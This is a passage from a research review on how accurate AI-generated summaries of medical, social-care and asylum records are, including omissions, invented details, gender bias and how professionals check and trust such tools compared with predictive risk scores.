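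Links are less reliable when a model draws an inference. In one of those calls, the doctor mentioned that a patient had cirrhosis and an altered mental state. The summary added hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver disease, which nobody on the call had diagnosed. Links to the doctor's actual remarks would have made the diagnosis look well supported. Goodman and colleagues give a simpler case, in which a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a cough, and the summary added "fever". Fever completes the typical picture of pneumonia, which is why the model added it and why a doctor might believe it.

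A link can also confirm an event but not the reason given for it. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary of a simulated record attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening diabetes control. The dose had gone up because the patient tolerated the drug, and the repeat blood test hadn't happened yet. A link to the prescription would have confirmed only the increase. Reviewers found a similar number of inaccuracies in the clinicians' summaries (12) and the AI's (11).

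*Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* looked at notes that a language model had rewritten for patients. The researchers counted 134 errors in 20 notes. Of these, 55 were speculation, which appeared in all but one note, and 13 were added emotion. Rewriting a note for patients is different from summarizing it for colleagues, but these errors show how a change of style can change the content.

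Omissions seem to be the most common problem. Ten physicians' comments on 147 of the San Diego summaries included 71 positive remarks, 46 complaints of missing information and five reports of hallucinations. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) also cites *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 summaries in which 47% of GPT-4's had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. TechTarget reports that physicians in a Stanford pilot flagged omissions in 25% of summaries and hallucinations in 2%. The rates vary partly because the studies counted errors differently, and some of the models are now old.

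Omissions are also the hardest errors to find. A nurse can look for inventions in a ten-sentence summary by checking those ten sentences, but looking for omissions requires going through the record, which averaged about 580 sentences per admission in the data that Lin and colleagues used. Reviewers who don't read the whole record will therefore tend to undercount omissions.

Links can occasionally reveal an omission by accident. One San Diego summary omitted that doctors were assessing a patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of its source notes. A physician who opened that note to check something else might have seen it. But no link will lead to a missing fact in a document that the tool never received.

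### The same file for a man and a woman

A reader normally sees only one summary of a file, so shifts in emphasis are easiest to study by changing one detail in the file and comparing the summaries. Rickman (2025) did this in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real records of older people from a London local authority. Social workers had written these 200- to 500-word texts to describe a person's care needs.

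Rickman used a language model to create a copy of each text with the person's gender swapped, then discarded pairs that didn't match sentence by sentence. He also removed texts that would not make sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. This left 617 pairs. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings, which produced 29,616 summaries. The models were BART and T5, both from 2019, and Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, both from 2024.

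Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Gemma showed the most, and described men's health problems more often and more directly. For example:

| Version about a man | Version about a woman |
|---|---|
| Treated for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | Had "subsequent health complications" |
| Has a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | Is "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations |
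| Is "unable to access the community" | "Is able to manage her daily activities" despite mobility and memory problems |

Gemma's summaries used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Its summaries for women also more often began by describing the document, as in "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", which uses up words without saying anything about the woman. To find out whether Gemma was inventing illnesses for men or leaving them out for women, Rickman searched all four models' summaries for 54 medical terms that did not appear in the original texts. There were only 18 such inventions in total, so omission was the main cause of the difference.

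The average differences were smaller than the examples suggest. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. The models' output is partly random, so any single pair could differ by chance. The evidence for bias comes from the pattern across hundreds of files. Rickman didn't test whether social workers would offer the women less care. An in-person assessment might correct a misleading first impression, though he doubts it would do so completely.

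The experiment shows why neither a source link nor the model's own explanation is enough. A link from "health complications" to the original note would appear to confirm the phrase. If a social worker asked Gemma why the phrase was so vague, it could plausibly answer that the summary had to be brief, but the man's version had room for all three illnesses.

Google responded that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women’s health care*, so the figures may not describe newer versions. The contrast with Llama 3 is more lasting evidence because it shows that models of the same period can treat the same files quite differently. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes that choosing a model is itself a clinical decision. Rickman has published the code, so a council could run the same test on its own records to inform that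 choice.

### Does the form of a summary change decisions?

Goodman and colleagues warned in 2024 that differences in a summary's length, organisation and tone could influence clinicians' decisions even when the summary was accurate, and they called for clinical studies of the effect. There is good reason to expect one, since in one experiment rewriting a percentage as a frequency made clinicians more reluctant to discharge a psychiatric patient. But that experiment changed only the format of one number, while summaries can differ in many ways at once.

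In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) come closest to a direct test. They took 100 written medical cases and had GPT-4 play both a doctor asking questions and a patient answering from the case description. GPT-4 then turned the patient's answers into a summary. Thirty-six medical students read the original cases, the conversations or the summaries, and none saw two versions of the same case. For each case, they decided whether the patient could manage at home, should see a clinician or needed something further, such as a test or referral.

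When the students read the summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and recommended tests or other resources about 20% less often. They also agreed with each other less. When four language models answered the same questions, their recommendations hardly changed on average, so a developer who used a model to check the summaries could have missed the effect on people.

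The experiment can't show whether the wording or missing facts caused the change. The simulated patient used everyday language and answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so details could be lost before GPT-4 began the summary. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the generated text may also have hidden or played down relevant information. They didn't score the decisions against correct answers, so the students may have become too relaxed about the patients or been too cautious before. A cleaner test would give professionals pairs of summaries like the two of Mrs Doyle's notes, but with the same facts in a different order.

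### Making summaries more specific and easier to check

Deciding in advance what every summary must cover can make selection less arbitrary. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to patients with heart failure. Medical experts listed the facts a doctor needs at admission, such as earlier heart procedures and the patient's weight without excess fluid. A language model searched the notes for each item, and a second step combined the answers under fixed headings, with references to the source notes at the end.

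Fixed headings make some omissions visible. If every falls summary had the heading "Blood pressure lying and standing", Mrs Doyle's nurse would see a blank space below it and know that the tool had found no reading. Ordinary prose leaves no gap where a fact is missing. However, headings can't show that a summary has left out something nobody thought to list, such as broken glasses.

Verma and colleagues tested their summaries with eight physicians, who answered 19 questions about each patient's heart failure. The physicians took an average of 9.5 minutes and got 86.7% of answers right with the summary and the full record, compared with 10.3 minutes and 88.1% with the record alone. Neither difference was statistically significant. Practice had a larger effect on time, and the physicians took about four minutes less on their last patient than on their first.

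Physicians who used the summary for more of the questions finished faster, but they chose when to use it, so they may have relied on it most when the answers were easy to find. The questions were also about the same disease that the headings covered, so the experiment can't show whether a physician who relied on such a summary would miss an unrelated problem.

The physicians valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom to find them, and some wanted each source to appear when they hovered over a statement. Links on individual sentences would remove the need to scroll. But Verma and colleagues compared having a summary with not having one, so their results don't show whether the references improved accuracy.

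A narrower format can also improve the writing. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* tested one-line AI summaries of emergency patients, using software that selected the notes and gave the model examples to follow. Reviewers who didn't know who had written each line rated the AI's as more accurate, complete and useful than physicians'. Readers know that a single line leaves out nearly everything, so they are less likely to mistake it for a complete account.

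A user's request can also make a summary more specific, but it can steer the answer. For example, "Summarise the evidence that she is safe at home" gives the model a conclusion to support, whereas "List every recorded fall and anything that might have caused it" only specifies what to look for.

Other tools search for omissions directly. Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR system learned from thousands of hospital admissions which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians tend to cover in their own summaries. For a new patient, it scores every sentence in the record for importance. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and the system lists any that are missing. This comes close to the list of weighted facts that summaries otherwise lack, but the weights reflect what clinicians tend to include, not how the summarising model selected its content.

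Two clinicians reviewed the system's ten leading suggestions for each of 25 AI summaries. Both confirmed at least one meaningful omission in 24 of the summaries. When a language model judged importance instead, they did so for only 12. Each check took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents. The clinicians often disagreed. At least one confirmed 141 of the 250 suggestions, but both confirmed only 71. A better language model could reduce fabrications, but it can't produce a complete summary if professionals don't agree on what one should contain.

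The system also learns clinicians' habits. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that patients' worries and social circumstances were among the details AI notes most often left out. If doctors' past summaries also tended to omit these details, a detector trained on those summaries would give Mrs Doyle's stairs a low score and raise no warning.

Pointing out a missing fact doesn't guarantee that anyone will add it. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested another detector, which highlights likely omissions and inventions, on three clinicians who were also co-authors of the study. Their reviews covered 79.0% of the omitted content with the highlights and 50.4% without them. But editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points whether or not the clinicians had seen the highlights, according to a GPT-5 check of the edited summaries.

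## Do professionals trust and check AI summaries?

Researchers who study summarising tools usually ask people whether they would keep using the tool and how confident they are in its accuracy, but the answers don't show whether people check the summaries.

### The Home Office pilots

The closest thing to a comparison of AI summaries with and without source references comes from the UK asylum system. Caseworkers decide whether an applicant has good reason to fear persecution, using the applicant's interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, and government notes on conditions in the applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of two tools, one for each kind of document.

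The first, Asylum Case Summarisation, turns an interview transcript into a short summary. It gave no references to the transcript, because its designers wanted to keep the pilot technically simple. The second, Asylum Policy Search, is a chat tool that finds and summarises the country notes relevant to a caseworker's question, and it did give references.

| | Interview summariser | Policy search |
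|---|---|---|
| Source references | No | Yes |
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Amount of information | 42% said it was right | Sufficient for 82% of queries |
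| Confidence | 23% not fully confident | 79% confident in its accuracy, 5% not |
| Would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The survey percentages come from very few people. Fewer than half of the caseworkers in the summariser's first phase responded, and the Home Office left out the second-phase survey results because only six people answered. The 65% who would keep using the summariser are 17 people, and the 23% who were not fully confident are probably six. In groups this small, chance could easily produce the gap between 65% and 54%.

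If everyone else who answered was fully confident in the summariser, confidence in it was 77%, close to the 79% for policy search. But the two surveys seem to have asked about confidence differently. The summariser also had an advantage because technical specialists read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. Policy search answers questions as caseworkers type them, so nobody could have filtered its answers beforehand.

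The tasks also differed. Caseworkers can search the country notes themselves, and some saw no benefit in using the tool instead. Three-quarters of those surveyed said the Home Office could improve policy search, for example by adding more sources. The department had limited the tool's functions, partly to prevent over-reliance. A 50-page interview is harder to search because the applicant may return to the same event several times in different words. Caseworkers might therefore value even an unreferenced summary of an interview more than a referenced answer about a country.

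Some of the summariser's users told interviewers that they had saved little time because the summary gave no references, which is better evidence that references matter. Suppose a summary contains 20 statements and saves 23 minutes before any checking. If a caseworker can check each statement in 30 seconds by following a link, checking them all takes 10 minutes and leaves a saving of 13 minutes. If there are no links and finding each passage in the transcript takes two minutes, checking takes 40 minutes, which is 17 more than the summary saved. The caseworker then has to give up either the time saving or much of the checking.

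Caseworkers with the summariser reviewed transcripts 32% faster, which works out at roughly 49 minutes instead of 72. The caseworkers recorded their own times. The evaluation doesn't show whether they found the important passages sooner or read less of the transcript.

The Home Office found no sign that either tool affected the quality of decisions. Reviewers checked a sample from each pilot, and similar proportions passed with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the summaries they considered flawed, so the summariser's pilot could not test what happens when a caseworker receives one.

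None of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summary had influenced their decisions, or that it could. That is hard to reconcile with the 77% of survey respondents who said it helped them understand the case quickly, since a first understanding of a case affects what a person looks for next. People's reports of such influence are also unreliable. The Allegheny County screener who could not recall ever changing a recommendation because of the risk score changed one while researchers were watching.

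### Routine use in asylum cases

Alsherif and Deen (2026) report in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from the Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, that the Home Office fully introduced policy search in July 2025 and that both tools use GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Norris (2026), a Home Office minister, says in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, that the summariser became operational on 27 April 2026.

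An MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, that staff regularly check the quality of interviews and decisions, and that the department was setting up a way to report problems. He did not say that specialists would read each summary first, as they had in the pilot. If the error rate is still 9% and nobody checks the summaries first, about one in eleven will reach a caseworker with a fault that specialists would have caught.

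The current error rate may differ from the pilot's. A week before the launch, Norris repeated the pilot's figures in an answer about error rates. He also did not mention adding source references in his answers that month, although the evaluation had suggested that designers could reconsider them.

Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers don't have to verify the tools' output against the source. This doesn't contradict the minister, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, without comparing the summary with it. Reading the transcript gives caseworkers a chance to notice a mistake, but they may read less attentively if they think they already know what the applicant said.

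The Open Rights Group, which campaigns on digital rights, also commissioned a legal opinion from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson (EIN, *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*). *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, published in March 2026, treats the lack of references as a missing safeguard.

The barristers' main argument about checking starts from the legal requirement that caseworkers consider every material fact. If caseworkers read the full transcript to confirm each summary, it is hard to see how the tool saves time. If they don't, they may miss something the summary left out, and a court could find the decision unlawful. The barristers suspect caseworkers will rely on the summaries to a material extent, because otherwise there would be little point in having them.

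The Home Office designed the summariser partly to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case, and users described the summary as a refresher. A caseworker who had already read the transcript could save time by reading the summary instead of rereading the transcript. This is much safer than reading only the summary, but the evaluation doesn't show how often caseworkers used it this way.

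The barristers' assumption that policy search also lacks references is less well supported, since users in the pilot reported that it usually gave enough of them. Their proposals for the summariser are more useful. They want software that makes caseworkers open the source material and keeps a record of each step. They also want the Home Office to show applicants the summaries of their interviews, and they consider it probably unlawful not to tell applicants about the AI. Their opinion is advice to a campaign group, not a court ruling. Showing applicants the summaries would also help catch omissions, because an applicant who told the interviewer about two arrests would notice a summary that mentioned only one, without searching 50 pages.

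### Hospital summaries with citations

Doctors at Stanford tested MedAgentBrief, a summarising tool that cites its sources, and published the results in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. The tool drafts part of the discharge summary, which a patient's other doctors read to learn what happened in hospital (Stanford University, 2026). Each night from August to early October 2025, it wrote an account of each patient's stay from the admission and progress notes. It then checked the draft against the notes, added citations and emailed the result to the patient's physician, who could use it or ignore it.

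The 11 physicians used AI text in 219 of 384 discharge summaries (57%). This figure measures willingness to use the tool but not how carefully physicians read the drafts, since it counts pasting in a whole draft the same as keeping two sentences after checking them.

The physicians also gave feedback on 100 drafts. They found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two, and judged that 88 had no potential for harm even if left unedited. However, the physicians had used 88 of the 100 drafts. They commented on 40% of the drafts they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and the unused drafts may well have been worse.

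TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that omissions typically involved plans for stable long-term conditions, doubts about the diagnosis, and emphasis on details that the draft mentioned only briefly. The researchers note that physicians could identify these gaps when they reviewed the drafts, but these physicians were treating the patients. A doctor who had spent three days unsure whether a patient had pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung would notice if the draft mentioned only pneumonia. The family doctor who receives the discharge summary a week later would not, and no citation would reveal the missing doubt. The count also excludes any omissions that the treating physicians missed.

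Physicians believed the tool saved far more time than the hospital's records show. In the records, the median time spent on a discharge summary fell from 10.7 minutes to 7.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. More than 65% of physicians thought the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, which is longer than the whole task had typically taken.

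The physicians may have been counting work that the records left out. Stanford University says a discharge summary takes 15 to 30 minutes to write, which suggests that doctors include the time spent reading the notes beforehand. If the tool shortened that reading, the records could understate the benefit. They could also overstate it, because the drafts arrived by email and the records may have missed time spent reading them there.

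The physicians' average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a 0-to-4 scale, though it rose for two of the ten who completed both surveys. The researchers suggest that the tool's main benefit is mental relief, because revising a draft is easier than starting from nothing. Their evidence for this is mixed, since *MedAgentBrief*, a conference abstract on the same pilot, reports no significant change in mental workload, and there was no comparison group to show whether burnout would have fallen anyway. If they are right, physicians could have good reason to keep using the tool even though its drafts often leave things out.

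### What edits and ratings reveal

Edits are a more direct sign of checking than survey answers. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (2025), physicians revised accounts of 100 hospital admissions to meet a quality standard. They changed an average of 31.5% of the text in AI-written accounts and 44.8% in physician-written ones. The researchers conclude that the AI's accounts were better. Those accounts were at least as complete, concise and coherent as the physicians', but they contained more invented content.

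The share of text that a person edits depends on how good the text is and how carefully the person reads it. A fluent summary needs few changes in style, whether or not it is accurate. An important correction can also be small. One of the San Diego summaries had a single wrong word that misstated the severity of a narrowed heart valve, and correcting one word in a 200-word summary changes only 0.5% of the text. A physician who polished a third of the sentences but missed that error would appear to have checked the summary thoroughly. The physicians in this experiment also had instructions to revise, so their edits don't show what they would do unprompted at the end of a shift.

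*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* measured trust in the summaries themselves at a Dutch hospital. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary in each pair came from AI. Two clinicians reviewed each summary, and both trusted it in 95.5% of cases when a physician had written it and in 85.3% when AI had. They rejected nine of the AI summaries outright and only partly trusted another 34.

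The two sets of summaries nevertheless had the same median quality score, 14 out of 15. The AI's summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Missing information therefore seems the most likely reason for the lower trust. A general dislike of AI is less likely because the clinicians didn't know which summaries the AI had written, though some may have recognised the style.

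Researchers have planted errors in predictions, but none of these studies planted them in summaries, so they can't show what share of mistakes readers catch. Researchers could give caseworkers summaries with one important fact removed and another altered, and provide source links for a random half of them. The software would log whether each person opened the transcript, and for how long. If the links helped people find the altered fact but not the missing one, a department would know it needed another safeguard against omissions.

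### How social workers check their notes

Many social workers now use tools that record a conversation, transcribe it and write a case note or assessment. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice*, reports that 85 local authorities used one such tool in 2025. Parker works at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that published a study of these tools in February 2026. The study included 39 interviews with social workers and managers across 17 authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British community interest company.

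The interviewees differed widely in how they checked the tools' output. In the transcript of CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, the institute's researcher Oliver Bruff describes social workers who went through every document line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system. Parker adds that some spent hours, and that it is unclear how much review is enough.

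Part of the difference seems to come from how reliable people think the tools are. Rowley's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the institute's report, which found that some social workers had seen misrepresentations that could directly cause harm, while others were "less aware of possible AI risks". Social workers who have never found a serious error have little reason to read line by line, and skimming makes them less likely to find one.

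Some of the errors were serious. One document recorded that a person had described suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned them in the conversation. Others contained the wrong names. Some covered the weather or a family's pets when the social worker wanted the note to focus on how the parents' arguments were distressing a child. One social worker called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

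Social workers could catch these errors because they had been present for the conversations. They could check the notes against their memory, as a reader can check a summary of a written file against linked sources, but memory fades and colleagues don't share it. In slides published by the National Academies, the rheumatologist Jinoos Yazdany describes a patient who had serious side effects from the drug tacrolimus. The doctor and patient agreed to stop it, but the AI note read "Continue tacrolimus." Although the doctor would spot the mistake immediately on reading the note, a colleague who saw the patient a month later would have no reason to doubt it.

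No interviewee told the institute that errors remained in their own records, but some worried about errors they had seen in colleagues' records. This is what one would expect if everyone misses some errors, because people know about the mistakes they corrected in their own notes, but only someone else is likely to find the ones they missed. Interviews about people's own checking will therefore make it look more effective than it is.

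Even a careful reader can't find some faults by checking one note at a time. Parker points out that slight but persistent gender bias may be harder to spot than a false statement. Rickman needed hundreds of paired summaries to show that Gemma understated women's health problems.

Other studies differ on how much work checking takes. Stephenson and Samuel, in *AI in social work*, describe a trial of a tool called Magic Notes with 91 staff in three English councils, commissioned by its maker, Beam. Several of the 11 people interviewed said it greatly reduced their writing time, but some edits took a long time because of inaccuracies and unfounded assumptions. *AI in local government* (2026), however, concludes that AI notes are typically "good enough" and easy for council officers to review. That seems more plausible for the minutes of a team meeting than for an assessment that a court might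 use to decide where a child will live.

### Rules and time for checking

Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland requires its staff to edit every note that Magic Notes produces. In the CELCIS webinar, its head of social work, Stephen Morgan, said staff in the pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on administration. The council trained 1,100 people, but only about 300 use the tool regularly. Use is voluntary, and Morgan said uptake is low because some staff are sceptical and others still lack confidence with a new skill. Low uptake is therefore poor evidence of whether staff trust the notes.

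Managers at the council also check that records are personal to the child or family and don't look as if AI wrote them. These checks should catch stock phrases and impersonal language, but a social worker could pass them by rewording a few sentences without correcting a false statement. To find false statements, managers would need to compare some of the notes with the recordings.

Thorough checking also takes time, which councils buy the tools to save. Bruff found that councils with few resources tend to evaluate the tools by how much time they save rather than by the quality of the records. Morgan said that some areas had used the saved time to give social workers more cases, which his own council had decided against. Parker argues that social workers should keep part of that time for reviewing. If a tool saves five hours a week and proper checking takes two, staff who are given five hours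 of new cases must skip the checking or work late.

The risk then falls mainly on the social worker. *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies*, from the British Association of Social Workers, reports the institute's warning that staff could face professional or legal consequences for errors in these notes. Kahl and colleagues likewise hold the physician responsible for verifying hospital summaries. This responsibility gives professionals a strong reason to check, but not more time or a quicker way to find the source.

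People who depend on social care also expect someone to check AI summaries. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (2026), Meers, Leishman, Salter and two colleagues randomly assigned English carers to read one of three versions of a care assessment. In one, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool wrote a summary and the social worker checked it. The third described the same tool but didn't mention a check. Jed Meers presented the results at the CELCIS webinar.

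Carers rated the third version much lower on almost every measure, including whether the process was fair and impartial. They rated the checked AI summary higher than handwritten notes for transparency, but lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. The carers weren't told how the social worker checked the summary, so they may have pictured something more careful than a two-minute skim.

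## Do professionals trust predictive tools more than summarising tools?

Professionals have good reasons to trust a narrow predictive tool with visible factors more than a summary. A hospital can test the tool's predictions against what happens to patients, but it has no equally simple test for a summary. Clinicians say that such tests matter to them. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026), 18 clinicians rated their trust in AI-generated scores at an average of 2.72, about neutral. The average rose to 4.39 when the question specified large-scale external validation, which means testing a score on many patients from elsewhere. The clinicians were responding to a description rather than to a score they had used.

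The basis of a prediction is also quicker to check. A nurse can compare three factors with Mrs Doyle's chart in a minute or two, but has to read the file to find what a summary left out. A prediction's limits are clearer too. The nurse can see from the label "fall within 30 days" that the score doesn't cover the chest infection, but a summary has no such label and can seem to cover everything important.

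Yet when researchers ask the same professionals about both kinds of tool, most prefer help with records and paperwork.

### What social workers say

For *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (2024), Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues interviewed 13 people from British social work in February and March 2023. Five worked on the front line, five in policy or management and three in universities. None wanted algorithmic decision systems, which include risk scores like Allegheny County's, but all were interested in AI that would leave more time for direct work with people.

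Some objected on principle. One said it was important to remember "how horrible it can feel" to think that a machine is making decisions about you. This is a stronger objection to a tool that decides than to one that only advises. Others thought data could not capture what they learn on a visit, such as "the feel of when you go into a house". That objection applies equally to an AI summary of the case notes, which can include only what someone wrote down.

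The interviewees also had doubts about some clerical tools. One thought automatic transcription would save "hours and hours a week", but another feared that families would chat less freely if they knew software was recording every word. Nearly half of the frontline workers doubted that AI could sort their email accurately. One person wanted machine learning to find out what makes an older person's move to a new home succeed. This is close to prediction, but it is meant to improve services rather than judge one family.

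Four of the five frontline workers had little experience of AI in their jobs, and ChatGPT was only a few months old, so they were comparing tools they had mostly not used. The British Association of Social Workers recruited the participants, partly through its own contacts, so the fact that they all agreed can't show how common the view is.

Two larger surveys had similar results. Rothera and Macdonald (2025), in *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*, asked social workers, employers and educators in England whether they agreed with claims about AI. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, commissioned the research and reports 203 responses, 155 of them from social workers, in *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work*. Borah, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Social Work Practice*,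 surveyed 1,179 social workers in the United States and asked those who used each kind of AI how useful it was.

| | Records and paperwork | Prediction and decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rothera and Macdonald: agree that AI can help | 83% (less administration), 69% (better case recording) | 48% (better-informed decisions), 46% (spotting needs and risks earlier) |
| Borah and colleagues: use AI for this | 29.1% (clinical documentation) | 4.2% (predicting risk) |
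| Borah and colleagues: users who find it very or extremely useful | 71% of 337 | 39% of 49 |

The English respondents chose to take part and were judging AI's potential, not rating particular tools. Most of those who used AI at work used generative AI, so they had far more experience with generative tools than with predictive ones. Although 48% agreed, the other 52% didn't necessarily disagree, because some may have had no opinion.

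In the American survey, the 39% represents only 19 people. Sampling error alone could put the true figure between about 25% and 52%, but even 52% is well below 71%. However, the two groups of users may differ. People who choose a note-writing tool are likely to be pleased with it, while people whose agency requires a risk score may not be. The survey also measured usefulness rather than trust, and a social worker can find a tool useful but still check every line it writes.

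Social workers' low opinion of predictive tools may be accurate. *Emerging use of AI in social work education and practice* (Haider, Ferguson and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month study by Clayton and colleagues (2020) that built models for children's services in four British local authorities. The models predicted eight outcomes, such as whether a case would escalate. On average, they missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten of their warnings were wrong. In an area with 100 children at risk, such a model would identify 20 of them, miss 80, and wrongly flag 30 other children.

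Professionals therefore don't always trust a tool whose output can be tested. Researchers could show how badly these models performed because each prediction was either right or wrong. To produce a comparable figure for a summarising tool, they would first have to agree on what each summary should have contained.

### Tracking progress in child welfare cases

*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at what practitioners might prefer to a risk score, based on a study at a large Canadian child welfare agency. The researchers worked with the agency because it was concerned that some families stayed involved with it for longer than necessary. Two of the co-authors who took part in the analysis worked there.

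Caseworkers at the agency draw up a service plan with each family, listing activities such as a father learning to control his anger. They then write notes about every visit, call and email. Moon and colleagues obtained 52,748 notes on 720 families whose cases had closed by June 2025, to find out whether a language model could identify the notes that showed work on the plan.

The researchers used a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on a local computer, so the notes never had to go to an outside company. For each note and activity, they instructed the model to summarise the note and then answer yes or no to whether the summary indicated progress. They tested this on 100 cases, 25 from each quarter of the range of case lengths. One researcher read all 6,031 notes in those cases and asked the two agency authors about the ambiguous ones.

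| Length of case | Agreement with the human reader | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes the model marked as relevant | Relevant notes the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80.4% | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 78.2% | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
| 233–387 days | 72.7% | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 73.0% | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

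kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. For the shortest cases, the published figures imply a chance agreement of about 50.5%, so kappa is (0.804 − 0.505) ÷ (1 − 0.505), or 0.604. Kappa was clearly lower in the two groups of longer cases, although it was slightly higher for the longest cases than for the group just below them.

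The model mostly erred by marking irrelevant notes as relevant, and it did this with almost half of the irrelevant notes in cases lasting 233 to 387 days. If a plan called for a "safety plan", which has a specific meaning in child welfare, the model tended to count any mention of safety as relevant. A manager who relied on its answers could think a family was working through its plan when the caseworker was dealing with a new crisis.

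Some of these errors should be easy to reduce. Moon and colleagues had removed the names from the notes, so the model often couldn't tell which parent had done something, and newer models are much more capable. Other errors came from questions that the agency's own staff haven't settled, which a better model can't resolve. In one case, the plan called for a mediator to help separated parents agree on custody and visits, but the caseworker reluctantly ended up mediating. The agency authors said that management might not count this as work on the plan, although caseworkers often go beyond their formal duties to build a relationship with a family.

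Despite these weaknesses, the two agency authors saw value in language models for following how a case develops, particularly compared with risk models that produce a single prediction. They had helped design the study and were judging the models' potential, and the study didn't include a risk score for comparison. The tools would also serve different purposes, since a language model would track what has happened in a case and a risk model estimates what will happen. The authors' preference may therefore have less to do with whether a tool produces prose or numbers than with the problem Allegheny's screeners complained about, that their score estimated the wrong thing.

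### Other studies, and a missing experiment

In a 2024 study by Whitney Nelson and colleagues, cited by Moon and colleagues, homelessness caseworkers also saw value in tools that summarise case notes, because the summaries could help them adapt services to each client.

In Singapore, 51 social service practitioners took part in research on a generative AI tool, 27 in design workshops and 24 by trying it with real case data. The research identified possible uses in documentation, assessment and staff supervision, as well as risks to practitioners' skills and clients' safety. Assessment and supervision require more judgement than documentation, so the interest in generative AI extends beyond clerical work. But the research covered only one kind of tool, so it can't show whether the practitioners would have trusted a risk score less.

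A search of research preprints found no experiment that gave professionals both a prediction and a summary for the same cases, though it could have missed one. Researchers already have measures that would suit such an experiment. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) collected 736 answers that physicians gave first alone and then with a language model's answer and its cited sources. When the physician was wrong and the model was right, physicians switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0% to 78.4%). No group received a numerical prediction instead, so the study can't show whether a prediction would have misled physicians less.

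Researchers could compare the two kinds of tool by giving nurses the same patient files with either a falls prediction or a summary. They could withhold the same fact from both tools, such as a drop in blood pressure, and record which nurses noticed the omission and what precautions each nurse chose. The experiment would also need a prediction that listed no risk factors and a summary that ended with a definite estimate of risk, to separate the effect of precision from that of visible reasons.

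### What else differs between the tools

Even a large and consistent preference for summarising tools would be hard to interpret, because the two kinds of tool do different jobs. A risk score bears directly on a decision that social workers are trained to make, so using one can feel like giving up part of the profession, whereas a summary seems to replace typing and reading. In the survey by Borah and colleagues, 40.8% of respondents said that ethical concerns about relying on AI for decisions were a challenge.

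Closeness to the decision can't explain everything, though. Among the 56 American social workers who rated AI for assessing clients' mental health, which isn't clerical work, 59% found it very or extremely useful, compared with 39% for risk prediction. The groups are small, so some of that gap may be chance, but social workers may object less to AI that helps them form a judgement than to AI that gives them a verdict.

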